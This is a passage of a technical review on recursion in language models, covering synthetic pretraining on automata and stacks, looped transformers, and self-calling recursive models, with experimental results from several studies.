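### Sorting, brackets and stacks

Simple programs other than automata can also produce training data. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues used programs that sort lists, remove duplicates or generate balanced brackets, as well as Rule 110. They began with tiny two-layer transformers and repeated each experiment ten times. In one test, the model read 30 pairs of symbols and then had to recall the partner of one symbol. Accuracy was about 10% without pretraining and 98% after pretraining on brackets.

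Each program helped with some skills and not with others. Rule 110 raised accuracy in adding ten-digit numbers, written with the last digit first, from 76% to 91%, but it did nothing for recall. The program that removes duplicates lowered accuracy on the same addition task to 45%. The benefit depended on the order of the tokens and disappeared when the researchers shuffled them within each sequence.

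Jiang and colleagues also tested larger models, with up to 1.3 billion weights, on ordinary data. Warming up on a few million tokens from a simple program, equal to 0.1–0.3% of the later training data, was enough to improve the loss. In their main experiments, models with a warm-up matched models without one using only 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. Their findings about where the benefit is stored differ from Lee and colleagues'. Attention layers mattered most for pure code, but transferring the layers of neurons worked better for prose. The two teams used different warm-up data, which may explain the difference.

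Perplexity can miss some effects of a warm-up. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained models with 135 and 360 million weights on a simulated stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first to come out. The sequence "add A, add B, remove, add C" leaves A and C, and the model has to output what is left. The models then trained on ordinary text, and finally on questions that take several steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace.

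The stack warm-up raised the smaller model's score on one set of such questions from 38.1 to 42.0, measured by overlap with the correct answer. Its perplexity on text was about the same as without a warm-up, and the larger model's was slightly worse. The gains were mostly on questions where each step depends on the previous one. Scores did not improve consistently on questions that compare or combine separate facts.

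A small change to the rule removed the benefit. Shinnick and colleagues replaced the stack with a queue, in which the first item added is the first to come out. The inputs stayed the same but the correct answers changed, so "add A, add B, remove, add C" now left B and C. Models trained on the queue predicted text about as well as the others, but did worse on the questions than models without any warm-up. As with elementary automata, the benefit depends on which simple rule is used.

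The stack helped most when it came at the very beginning, less when the researchers inserted it partway through the text, and not at all when it came afterwards. The advantage of an early warm-up remained after 2.7 billion tokens of text. This suggests that the stack affects how a model learns from text, rather than adding a separate skill that the model could pick up at any time.

### Gains that disappear under different conditions

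The most serious challenge to these results comes from *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026). They repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, with a model of 400 million weights, and found that a warm-up on automata improved perplexity by 5.4%, compared with 8.6% in the original. They then reduced the standard deviation of the token vectors' random starting values from 1 to 0.02. The model without a warm-up improved by 9.0%, more than it had with automata, and the models with and without a warm-up became indistinguishable.

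Lee and colleagues had tested a related explanation by giving fresh random weights the same overall statistics as the weights of a model trained on automata. This recovered almost none of the gain, which shows that the automata had created real structure in the weights. But Stern and colleagues' result suggests that some of this structure made up for bad starting values, which a programmer can fix by changing a single number. They did not search again for the best amount of automaton data after changing the starting values, so a small gain might still be possible in their experiment.

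A broader set of experiments found that a warm-up on automata or brackets improved even well-initialised models when only 50 or 100 million tokens of text were available. The advantage disappeared with a billion tokens. Stern and colleagues then fixed the total amount of computation, so that any computation used for a warm-up left less for text. Under that limit, the warm-up never produced a lower loss on text than training on text alone. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, repeated training on that text worked better than using some of the computation for automata.

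This contradicts the finding that automata are a better warm-up than ten times as much text. One possible reason is that Lee and colleagues treated the text warm-up as a separate phase and restarted the optimiser, which adjusts the size of each training step, before the main training. Stern and colleagues found that such a restart makes the final result worse when both phases use text, so they ran the two phases as one. Veitsman and colleagues also found that additional English text beat every kind of non-language data by a wide margin. Their automata did not consistently improve scores on language tests. Even sequences of random numbers slightly lowered the loss on text, so part of the effect may not need a rule.

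Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found evidence to the contrary in models with up to 7 billion weights. At 3 billion weights, a warm-up on neural cellular automata raised the average score on ten tests by 1.2 percentage points, and a warm-up on brackets raised it by 1.3. A text warm-up of the same length made little difference. The benefit of brackets persisted after 100 billion tokens of text, and a 7-billion-weight model also gained an average of 0.6 points. However, most of these comparisons rest on a single training run each, and the team did not vary the starting values that had made such a difference in Stern and colleagues' experiments.

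Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that warming up a model by training it to remove duplicates, one of the best warm-up tasks in Jiang and colleagues' study, lowered the average score by 7.2 points. They point out that this task only requires a model to remember which tokens it has seen, not where. The amount of training may also matter, since Yamaguchi and colleagues' warm-up used about a billion tokens, hundreds of times as many as Jiang and colleagues needed to see an improvement.

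The positive and negative results are easier to reconcile if we consider text prediction and task performance separately. Stern and colleagues' main conclusion is about text prediction, while the stack improved performance on multi-step questions without improving prediction. Stern and colleagues' broad test suites mostly showed no overall gain, but performance improved on some individual tasks and got worse on others. A warm-up can therefore help with a particular skill even if it is a poor way to lower prediction loss.

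### What transfers to language

Automata seem to teach models to use earlier parts of a sequence to predict later ones. Lee and colleagues describe this as inferring a hidden rule. Yamaguchi and colleagues offer a narrower explanation, that models learn to retrieve a particular earlier item. In their experiments, warm-up on brackets consistently improved a model's ability to repeat a list of words from earlier in a text, but did not consistently affect its ability to recognise grammatical sentences. The three kinds of warm-up that helped all require the model to retrieve a particular earlier item.

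A model often could not predict an automaton by retrieval alone. With ten possible values, a cell and its eight neighbours can form a billion different patterns, but a sequence of 27 grids contains fewer than 4,000 cells. Unless the automaton settles into a few recurring patterns, the model will often encounter a neighbourhood it has not seen before and have to generalise from similar ones, which is closer to inferring a rule. None of the language tests separates retrieval from rule inference, because improving at either could also make a model better at reading a long passage.

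It is less certain that models keep the original skill. Stern and colleagues kept testing their models on the warm-up data and found that performance started to fall as soon as the models switched to text. Mixing automata into the text throughout training prevented this loss but did not reliably improve text prediction. For multi-step questions, however, Shinnick and colleagues found that an early warm-up worked better than later or mixed exposure. A model might lose the ability to predict automata but keep some of the attention patterns it developed for them.

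The grids of numbers that automata produce contain no knowledge of the world, so a model cannot learn from them what a birthplace is or who directed a film. Lee and colleagues tested how well a model predicted web text while it was training only on automata. Its predictions improved slightly at first, but progress on text soon diverged from progress on automata. After the automata, they trained all their language models on at least 4 billion tokens of text, code or mathematics.

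Yamaguchi and colleagues also removed all web text from the main training, leaving only code and mathematics, and the average benefit of a bracket warm-up fell from 1.9 points to 0.2. The tests were mostly in English, so a model trained on little English prose had few chances to use any improvement in its ability to look things up.

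## Recursion inside the model by reusing its layers

The experiments with automata changed a model's training data but not its design. Looped models have a different design, which applies the same layers repeatedly to each token. This makes them more like cellular automata, which also apply one rule repeatedly.

### The design of a looped model

Many looped models have three parts. The opening layers run once and turn the tokens into vectors that take the context into account. A shared block of layers then runs r times, and each round starts from the vectors that the previous round produced. Finally, the closing layers run once and turn the last vectors into a prediction. Some designs also add the output of the opening layers back in before each round, so that the original text stays available to the block. In symbols:

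```
e      = opening(text)
h(0)   = e
h(t+1) = block(h(t), e)     for t = 0, ..., r − 1
output = closing(h(r))
```

Most larger looped models follow one of two examples, Huginn and Ouro. Huginn has 3.5 billion weights, with two opening layers, a repeated block of four layers and two closing layers. Its developers chose the number of loops at random during training, averaging 32. Ouro comes in versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights and runs its whole stack of layers four times.

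Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained models of both designs with 730 million weights on the same text. Huginn's design did better on all ten tests. Looping only the middle of the network made the biggest difference in mathematics, where it raised the score on MATH500, a set of hard problems, from 20.8% to 32.8%. Adding the opening layers' output back in before each round improved coding but lowered mathematics scores by about three points.

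### Combining facts that training kept apart

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary transformers struggle with questions that require combining two facts, such as who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is. The early layers identify the performer as John Lennon, and later layers then have to identify his spouse as Yoko Ono. But each layer has its own weights, so if only the early layers contain the fact about Lennon's spouse, the model identifies Lennon too late to look it up. A looped model runs the same layers again, so every fact is available in every round.

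They tested this idea in an invented world with 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts, each linking one entity to another by a relation. Every entity and relation had its own token, so a two-step question had only three tokens, one for the starting entity and two for the relations. The model had to name the entity at the end of the chain without writing anything before its answer.

The training data contained every fact on its own, along with 273,600 two-step questions built from only 95% of the facts. Nearly 2,000 test questions combined facts from the other 5%, which the models had learned individually but never seen in combination.

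An ordinary four-layer transformer failed completely on those questions. When the same four layers ran twice, the model learned to answer some of them, and its accuracy levelled off after about 7,000 passes through the training data. When the layers ran four times, accuracy levelled off after about 2,000 passes and in less time overall, even though each pass needed more computation.

An ordinary eight-layer transformer never learned to answer these questions, however long it trained. It performs as much computation as four layers that run twice, and it has weights for twice as many layers, so neither extra computation nor extra weights can explain the looped model's success.

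The model with four loops learned in three stages. It memorised the training questions within about a hundred training passes. After much longer training, it began to answer new questions about the 95% of facts that it had already seen in combinations, a delayed jump called grokking. It started to answer questions about the other 5% only when it was almost perfect at these, thousands of passes after it had memorised the training set.

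Kohli and colleagues also examined a model with two loops by feeding the vectors from each layer straight into its output step, which shows what the model would predict at that point. During memorisation, the final answer appeared, but the linking entity (John Lennon in the example) did not reliably appear. Later, the linking entity appeared first and the answer followed in deeper layers. In the last stage, this also happened for the facts that training had kept apart. In the ordinary eight-layer model, the linking entity for those facts appeared too, but only from about layer seven, which left too few layers for the second step.

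To check that these vectors affected the answer, the researchers corrupted the first half of a question, restored the correct vector at one layer, and measured how much the right answer recovered. In the looped model, restoring the vector at any layer in the first round helped. The researchers controlled the training data and could rule out recall, so this is good evidence that the model combined known parts in a new way, which is the mildest grade of novelty.

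### Chains longer than those in training

A longer chain is a stricter test because the model has to repeat a procedure more times than any training example required. In Kohli and colleagues' first such test, models trained on chains of up to 40 steps appeared to solve chains of 80, but they had learned a shortcut. Their answers depended mainly on the last few relations, which the researchers discovered by swapping individual vectors between two 60-step questions. The shortcut worked because many chains with the same ending led to the same entity.

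The researchers then built a world of 200 entities and 10 relations in which every relation paired the entities one to one. The model could no longer find the answer from the last few relations alone, because each starting entity led to a different end. Training began with single facts and two-step chains, and added longer chains each time the model reached 95% accuracy on the current length. An ordinary four-layer transformer got no further than two or three steps. A four-layer model with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 steps, and a model whose number of loops varied between two and eight during training got past 20.

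That model took more than 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four, but very few more to master chains of up to 19. It seems to have learned a general procedure for following a chain, which would be a new internal rule.

To compare models fairly on chains longer than those in training, the researchers trained several models on chains of up to 12 steps. When run for more loops than in training, a model trained with six loops solved chains of 14 steps, and one trained with eight loops solved chains of 19. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers could not solve chains longer than those they had learned. Looped models also suit other tasks that involve repeating one short procedure. On Rule 54, for example, a looped model found the brute-force solution of applying the rule step by step.

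Looping alone did not guarantee success. Models trained with four loops or fewer gained nothing from extra loops at test time. The researchers also had to set some of the starting weights to zero, so that the block at first passed its input through unchanged. With standard random starting weights, results varied widely across five runs that differed only in their random seed. One model gained nothing from extra loops, and three improved at first but got worse as the loops continued. A claim that the conjecture's ingredients are sufficient would also have to account for the number of training loops and the choice of starting weights.

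### When extra loops do harm

Even the successful models did worse if they ran for too long. Kohli and colleagues measured the margin between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. The margin grew with the number of loops up to a peak and then shrank, and the peak was lower for longer chains. For the model trained with a varying number of loops, running more than 15 loops did not further improve results on chain lengths it hadn't been trained on.

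The same problem affects larger models. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies how the vectors move from one loop to the next. Ideally, they would settle at a fixed point, where another loop changes nothing, and this point would give the right answer. The researchers trained a single looped layer to add four-digit numbers and found two failures, depending on where the layer rescaled its vectors. In one arrangement, the vectors grew until the answers collapsed. In the other, they stayed within bounds but settled at points that gave wrong answers. Adding separate opening and closing layers made little difference.

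Their remedy is a penalty during training. Near a fixed point, each loop multiplies a small disturbance by some factor. If the largest such factor, the spectral radius, is below 1, disturbances die away and the vectors settle. The penalty pushes an estimate of this factor down, while the number of loops varies at random. On four-digit addition, accuracy then stayed at 100% however many loops the model ran. The results for Ouro on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, were less clear-cut:

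| Version of Ouro (1.4 billion weights) | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9% | 75.2% | 58.2% |
| Further training without the penalty | 76.0% | 80.1% | 60.1% |
| Further training with the penalty and varied loops | 75.9% | 82.0% | 74.5% |

At eight loops, the original scored about 20 points below its highest score and the stabilised version about 8 points below its own. The penalty prevented most of this loss, but eight loops were still no better than four.

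For one family of models, running the layers twice worked best. *LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained four coding models, each with 7 billion weights, on 18 trillion tokens each. The models differed only in how many times they ran their layers. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real faults in software projects, the model scored 43.0% with one pass, 64.4% with two, 27.6% with three and 22.4% with four. The comparison held only the number of weights and the training data constant, so the large gain from the second pass came with more computation per token.

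The collapse after the second pass may be partly due to an unusual feature of these models. Each token receives the previous pass's vector from its left neighbour instead of its own, so that different passes can run in parallel. The researchers found that this mismatch stayed about the same size with each pass, while the useful change to the model's predictions was largest in the second. They concluded that the harm from the mismatch soon outweighs the benefit of another pass. A looped model without this shortcut would not have the mismatch, so the result does not show that two passes are best in general.

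### What one loop is worth

A loop saves weights but not computation. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how much of the value of new layers a repeated block provides. They completed 116 training runs with six different computing budgets, and every model ran 20 layers per token:

| Loops | Opening + shared + closing layers | Layers stored | Layers run |
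|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ordinary layers | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 + 8 + 2 | 12 | 20 |
| 4 | 2 + 4 + 2 | 8 | 20 |
| 8 | 2 + 2 + 2 | 6 | 20 |

They then fitted one formula for the loss L to all the runs:

L = E + A(N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

N_once is the number of weights in the layers that run once, N_rec is the number in the shared block, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and A, B, α and β are constants that set how fast the loss falls. The exponent φ measures how much repeating the shared block helps. If φ were 1, a block that runs four times would count as four different blocks, and if it were 0, the extra runs would add nothing.

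The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53. At this value, a block looped four times counts as about 1.9 blocks (4^0.46), and a block looped eight times counts as about 2.6.

An ordinary model with a billion weights in 20 layers has 50 million per layer. The version with four loops stores only eight layers, or about 410 million weights including the small component that adds the opening layers' output back in. Its four opening and closing layers each count as one ordinary layer and its four shared layers each count as 1.9, so together they are equivalent to about 11.6 ordinary layers, or 580 million weights. The looped model therefore performs like an ordinary model with 580 million weights, but it takes as much compute to train as one with a billion because it still runs 20 layers per token.

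With the same computation, ordinary models always reached a lower loss than the basic looped ones, and the difference grew with the number of loops. With four loops, the difference was 0.05 to 0.08 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). A later pair of runs with about 20 times the largest earlier budget gave a difference of 0.061 nats, so the disadvantage did not disappear with scale.

The exponent depends on the design. When Schwethelm and colleagues kept two parallel copies of the vectors between rounds and let the model learn how to mix them, φ rose to 0.65. A common training shortcut calculates the slopes for only the later half of the loops, which saves computation that can go into training on more text. With this shortcut the loss improved, but φ fell to 0.38. The improvement came from the additional text and a wider network, while each loop contributed less than before.

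Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that looping can be worthwhile when models are compared by time on real hardware instead of by arithmetic. Their model, Loopie, has 20 billion weights and runs each layer twice before moving on to the next. Storing fewer layers frees memory, so the hardware can process larger batches more efficiently. They compared Loopie with an ordinary model of 30 billion weights that took the same time per training step. Loopie was ahead after roughly 600 billion tokens, though by a simple estimate it performed 1.42 times as much arithmetic as the ordinary model. This result does not contradict Schwethelm and colleagues' exponent, because the two teams held different quantities constant. Gao and colleagues also found that the benefit of looping relative to adding new layers was greatest with two loops.

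### Measuring depth by cutting loops short

The easiest way to find out how much a trained model relies on its loops is to stop early and measure how much worse it gets. Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) show in *Beyond Depth Truncation* that this method can exaggerate the contribution of depth. Their main example is their own model with 543 million weights, which they describe as undertrained. It has 16 opening layers followed by two shared blocks that each run four times. Stopping after the first of these eight rounds raised the loss on mathematical text from 1.22 to 2.64 nats, so depth appeared to lower the loss by 1.43 nats.

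They then split this difference into steps. Rounds within a block share their weights but carry different learned labels that mark their position. The researchers could therefore run all eight rounds while repeating the first one, label included:

| Change in how the model runs | Loss before and after | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first round eight times instead of stopping after it | 2.64 → 1.96 | 48% |
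| Use the first block's four different rounds, then repeat the fourth | 1.96 → 2.00 | −3% |
| Run both blocks as in training | 2.00 → 1.22 | 55% |

More than half of the apparent benefit of depth came from bringing in the second block, which has its own weights. The differences between rounds within the first block contributed almost nothing, and two other versions of the model gave similar results. Dau and colleagues conclude that depth itself added almost no measurable quality in this model.

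That conclusion goes too far if depth means the number of times a block runs on its own output. Repeating the first round eight times is still recursion, and it accounts for 48% of the difference. The researchers note that in Huginn, which has only one shared block, repeating a round is the same as adding depth. Their experiment shows that early stopping overstates the value of looping, but it doesn't show that looping has no value.

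Stopping early also makes the output step assign badly scaled probabilities, because in training it received only vectors from the eighth round. Correcting the scale with a single number removed 26% of the apparent difference, a share that overlaps with those in the table. In one version, 1,000 more training steps with a randomly varied number of rounds reduced the scaling error from 30% of the difference to 5%. The same amount of extra training with all eight rounds barely changed the error.

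Huginn was trained with varying numbers of loops from the start and showed no such error. Increasing the number of loops from 1 to 32, the average in training, lowered its loss by about 1.83 nats, but almost all of this gain came in the first 16 loops.

### A new kind of generalisation or more computation

Kohli and colleagues' results on two-step questions are the best evidence that looping adds more than extra computation. An ordinary transformer with as much computation as the looped model, and more weights, could not combine the separated facts. Measurements inside the networks explain why. Reusing the weights lets a model apply what it learned for one step at any other step.

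In larger language models, looping looks more like additional computation that needs no additional weights. Huang and colleagues compared a looped model with two ordinary ones after all three had trained on 336 billion tokens. One ordinary model had as many weights as the looped model, and the other ran as many layers:

| Test | Ordinary, 28 layers, 0.73 billion weights | Looped, 28 layers stored, 112 run | Ordinary, 112 layers, 2.9 billion weights | Share of the gap that looping closed |
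|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 25.2 | 28.6 | 38.8 | 25% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 39.9 | 47.3 | 54.9 | 49% |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 31.0 | 39.0 | 40.9 | 81% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29.1 | 62.0 | 64.2 | 94% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 12.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 | 57% |

Looping helped most on tests where the model had to work something out and least where it had to recall facts, which is plausible because looping adds processing without adding storage. But the ordinary model that ran as many layers still scored higher on every test in the table. In a second comparison, each layer contained many alternative sets of neurons and used only two of them per token. The looped model had a quarter of the ordinary model's stored weights, but it matched that model on MATH500 and scored higher on GSM8K (83.6% against 80.8%). Huang and colleagues did not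 repeat their runs with different random seeds, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Schwethelm and colleagues repeated some of their runs and found no reliable difference between looped and ordinary models in mathematics or simple reasoning, though their models were smaller.

Large models also haven't matched the small ones in going beyond their training. Schwethelm and colleagues conclude from earlier work that general language models gain little from running more loops than they trained with, and Ouro's decline at eight loops fits this conclusion. Kohli and colleagues' models followed chains of 19 steps after training on 12, but only with single-token names and one kind of question.

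Models can also combine facts without looping. The ordinary transformer in Kohli and colleagues' experiment answered new questions about facts it had already seen in other combinations, because training on those combinations had led its later layers to store the facts. More varied training can therefore partly replace looping. An ordinary model can also write "John Lennon" as an intermediate answer, or make a self-call to obtain it, and then run its early layers again with the name in the text.

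## Recursion through written reasoning and self-calls

The loop in which a language model predicts a token, adds it to the text and runs again follows a single rule. If x(t) is the text after t steps and f is the network together with its method for choosing a token, then

x(t+1) = x(t) followed by f(x(t))

Like an automaton, this process repeatedly applies a fixed rule to its state to get the next state, but its state is a growing text.

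### What written steps add

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a list describes 50 swaps of two cups each. A model that has to answer immediately must work out the combined effect of all 50 swaps within a fixed number of layers. If it can write down the ball's position after each swap, it only has to apply one swap at a time to the last position it wrote.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can, provided that its vectors get slightly longer as the text does. Without written steps, the number of layers limits how many computations a transformer can perform one after another. Writing T steps raises that limit to T. In experiments on tasks such as repeated squaring and combining permutations (the cups are an example), transformers without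 written steps needed very many layers or failed completely.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal found that a number of reasoning steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while a number proportional to the length itself adds more on sequential problems. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly 10 steps versus 1,000. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes how the model does this. It writes down the machine's state and the contents of its memory, then carries out one more of the machine's steps with each new stretch of text.

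According to the same overview, nearly all known results place transformers without written steps in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Computer scientists believe that many problems lie outside this class. If they are right, those problems require some form of recursion, unless the network gets deeper as the problem gets longer. This is the best support so far for the claim that one of the conjecture's ingredients is necessary, although it applies only to certain kinds of problem.

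### Calls, returns and the stack

Written reasoning has a practical drawback, which is that every step stays in the text. A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, its context, and long calculations eventually fill it. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, use a self-calling model, which keeps each context short with two operations:

- A call pauses the current context and opens a new one that contains only a subtask.
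- A return closes that context, discards the working, and adds only the answer to the context that made the call.

The paused contexts wait in a stack, and the model sees only the one on top. One of the puzzles in the paper asks which of five scientists could join a project. Only Alice and Carol matter for the solution, because four of the five conditions already conflict:

1. Alice joins or Carol stays out.
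2. Alice stays out or Carol joins.
3. Alice joins or Carol joins.
4. Alice stays out or Carol stays out.

The model looks for a solution by making an assumption and calling itself to test it:

| Step | Contexts in the stack (active one last) | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puzzle | Calls itself to test "Alice joins" |
| 2 | Puzzle → Alice joins | Condition 2 now requires Carol to join, so it calls itself to test that |
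| 3 | Puzzle → Alice joins → both join | Condition 4 fails, so it returns "No" |
| 4 | Puzzle → Alice joins | No alternative remains, so it returns "No" |
| 5 | Puzzle | Calls itself to test "Alice stays out" |
| 6 | Puzzle → Alice stays out | Condition 1 requires Carol to stay out, so it calls itself to test that |
| 7 | Puzzle → Alice stays out → both stay out | Condition 3 fails, so it returns "No" |
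| 8 | Puzzle → Alice stays out | No alternative remains, so it returns "No" |
| 9 | Puzzle | Both assumptions have failed, so it answers "No" |

By step 5, the top-level context contains one short note about the first assumption and none of the reasoning behind it. The stack never holds more than three contexts. A puzzle with many more scientists would need a deeper stack but hardly any more text in each context. For these puzzles, the researchers also put the original conditions at the start of every context so each copy of the model could check them.

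### What unlimited call depth could compute

Yang, Srebro and Li's theorems compare the problems a model could solve with the same context length but different call depths. Let n be the length of the input and S(n) the length of the longest context, which must be at least n. TIME(T) is the class of problems a computer can solve in T steps, and SPACE(S) is the class it can solve with S units of memory. RM(S, D) is the class a self-calling model can solve with contexts of length S and at most D contexts in the stack. O(S) means "at most a constant times S", and A ⊆ B means B includes every problem in A.

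| Arrangement | Theorem | What it can solve if S(n) is a polynomial in n |
|---|---|---|
| No calls, only written steps | TIME(O(S)) ⊆ RM(O(S), 1) ⊆ TIME(about S²) | P: problems solvable in polynomial time |
| A fixed number of levels | SPACE(S) ⊆ RM(O(S), O(1)) | PSPACE: problems solvable with polynomial memory |
| Unlimited levels | TIME(2^O(S)) ⊆ RM(O(S), ∞) | EXPTIME: problems solvable in exponential time |

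A fixed number of levels has no advantage over the simpler method of having a single model regularly replace its text with a summary and continue from there. Summarising already reaches SPACE(S), and another theorem shows that no system with a fixed number of levels and the same memory limit can go beyond it, apart from constant factors. Only a depth that grows with the problem can go further, and even this advantage depends on the widely held belief that EXPTIME contains problems outside PSPACE.

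The proof for unlimited depth has the model simulate a computer recursively. To find the computer's state after step t, the model calls copies of itself to find the state and the relevant memory symbol after step t − 1, then looks up what the computer does next. Those copies make the same calls for step t − 2, and so on back to the start. Each context needs only the input, the number t and a few short answers. Writing t takes about log₂ t binary digits (20 for the millionth step), so the contexts stay short even for very long computations.

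Simulating a computation this way takes an enormous number of calls. The paper's upper bound for T steps is proportional to 4^T, which is already about a trillion when T is 20. Different copies work out the same answers repeatedly. Storing earlier answers would avoid most of this repetition, but the basic model has nowhere to store them. Simulating a million steps also takes a stack about a million levels deep, and in general the depth may grow exponentially with S.

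A further limitation is that the theorems prove suitable weights exist for an idealised transformer, whose attention picks out exactly the positions with the highest score, but not that training would find them. Rule 110's universality has a similar limitation, because somebody has to supply the right starting row. Neither result supports the claim that recursion is enough to produce new behaviour.

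### Teaching a model to search

Yang, Srebro and Li taught models to make calls by showing them complete searches. They first fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights on logic puzzles like the one about the scientists. A standard search algorithm generated the examples, including every call and return. The training puzzles were easy or medium, with at most 30 conditions, while the hard test puzzles had 31 to 50. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

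| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-calling model, 3 billion weights | 98% | 95% | 64% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion weights | 88.0% | 64.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 55.2% | 48.8% |

The small model did much better than far larger ones, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the calls. The small model had trained on the search procedure, while the larger models only received a prompt. The researchers also did not train an ordinary model on the same searches written out as one text. The 64% score on hard puzzles is less certain than the other results, because it comes from 100 test puzzles and has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

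Their second experiment made a fairer comparison. It used Go on a 4 × 4 board, where an exact solver can determine which player can force a win. Three copies of a transformer with 3.2 million weights learned from the same solutions, each in a different format. One wrote the whole search as a single text, another could erase finished parts and keep their results, and the third used calls and returns.

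| Measure | One full text | Text with erasing | Calls and returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire search correct, familiar lengths | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Entire search correct, longer searches | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Right winner, familiar lengths | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Right winner with a valid proof, familiar lengths | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Most tokens visible at once | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

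The longer searches had about ten times as many tokens as those in training, and the self-calling model still reproduced more than a third of them without a mistake. For the first two rows, however, the researchers gave the model the correct text up to each token and checked its next prediction. These scores measure how well it had learned each step, excluding the effects of its own earlier mistakes. All three models could also name the winner even when their search was flawed.

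In both experiments, people chose how to divide the problem. The models learned to apply a known procedure to longer cases, but did not discover that a problem could be split into subtasks.

### Isolated contexts and unfamiliar problems

Shorter contexts save computation and may also change what a model learns. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, tested this on small expressions in which only the last digit of each result is kept. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), a model first calls itself on double(2) and gets 4. The square of 4 is 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. They trained two copies of a six-layer transformer on the same calculations. One had the full written trace as context at every step, while the other had only the context of the current call.

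When the test problems resembled the training problems, the copy with the full trace needed more examples but became just as accurate. The difference is small because, by a theorem in the paper, a transformer that reads the full trace can pick out the current context and apply the same rule to it with only a few extra layers and a constant factor more weights.

On longer calculations the two copies behaved very differently. No calculation in training had more than 595 tokens.

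| Length compared with the training limit | Current context only | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| Half to full length | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

With ten possible digits, a score near 10% is about what guessing would achieve. Some of the self-calling model's errors on the longest calculations came from single contexts longer than any in training. Excluding those cases, its accuracy in the last row rises to 85.0%.

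The researchers suspected that the full trace lets a model learn a shortcut instead of the intended rule, so they planted shortcuts in the training data. In one set of problems, a hidden calculation produced a digit z. The main calculation received only z⁴ and had to add a second number to it. During training, the second number always made the total equal z again. If z was 3, z⁴ is 81, which becomes 1, and the second number was 2. A model with access to the hidden calculation could copy the 3. When the researchers changed the second number to break this pattern, the full-trace model's accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0%, and it answered z in 92.7% of cases. The self-calling model, which had no access to z, got 87.3% right.

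Five other planted shortcuts gave similar results. The full-trace model's accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, while the self-calling model scored at least 86.0%. Yang, Li and colleagues chose shortcuts that were not visible in the current context, and excluded designs in which the self-calling model could learn them too. The experiment therefore shows how isolation can help, but not how often such shortcuts occur in ordinary training. A self-calling model can still learn a shortcut that its current context contains, and the theory does not guarantee success on new kinds of subtask.

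These results complicate the conjecture because the benefit came from combining recursion with a restriction. The full-trace model had more information and could represent the right rule, but the lack of restriction also let it learn a simpler, wrong one.

### Self-calls with large models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, use self-calls to read inputs that are too long for the model's context. They store the input as a variable in a Python program and at first give the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model then writes code that searches the input, cuts it into pieces and calls the model again on each piece. The program keeps the results in other variables, so they don't fill up the model's context.

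Here depth counts only the levels below the top one. At depth 0 the model can run code but cannot call language models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary language models, and at depth 2 the models it calls have their own Python programs and can make further calls. The first version of the paper relied on depth 1, but a later revision tested limits from 0 to 3. The scores below are percentages. OOLONG requires a model to classify nearly every entry in a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to compare nearly all pairs of entries. BrowseComp-Plus spreads the answer over a few of 1,000 documents, and CodeQA consists of questions about large software projects.

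| Model and test | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
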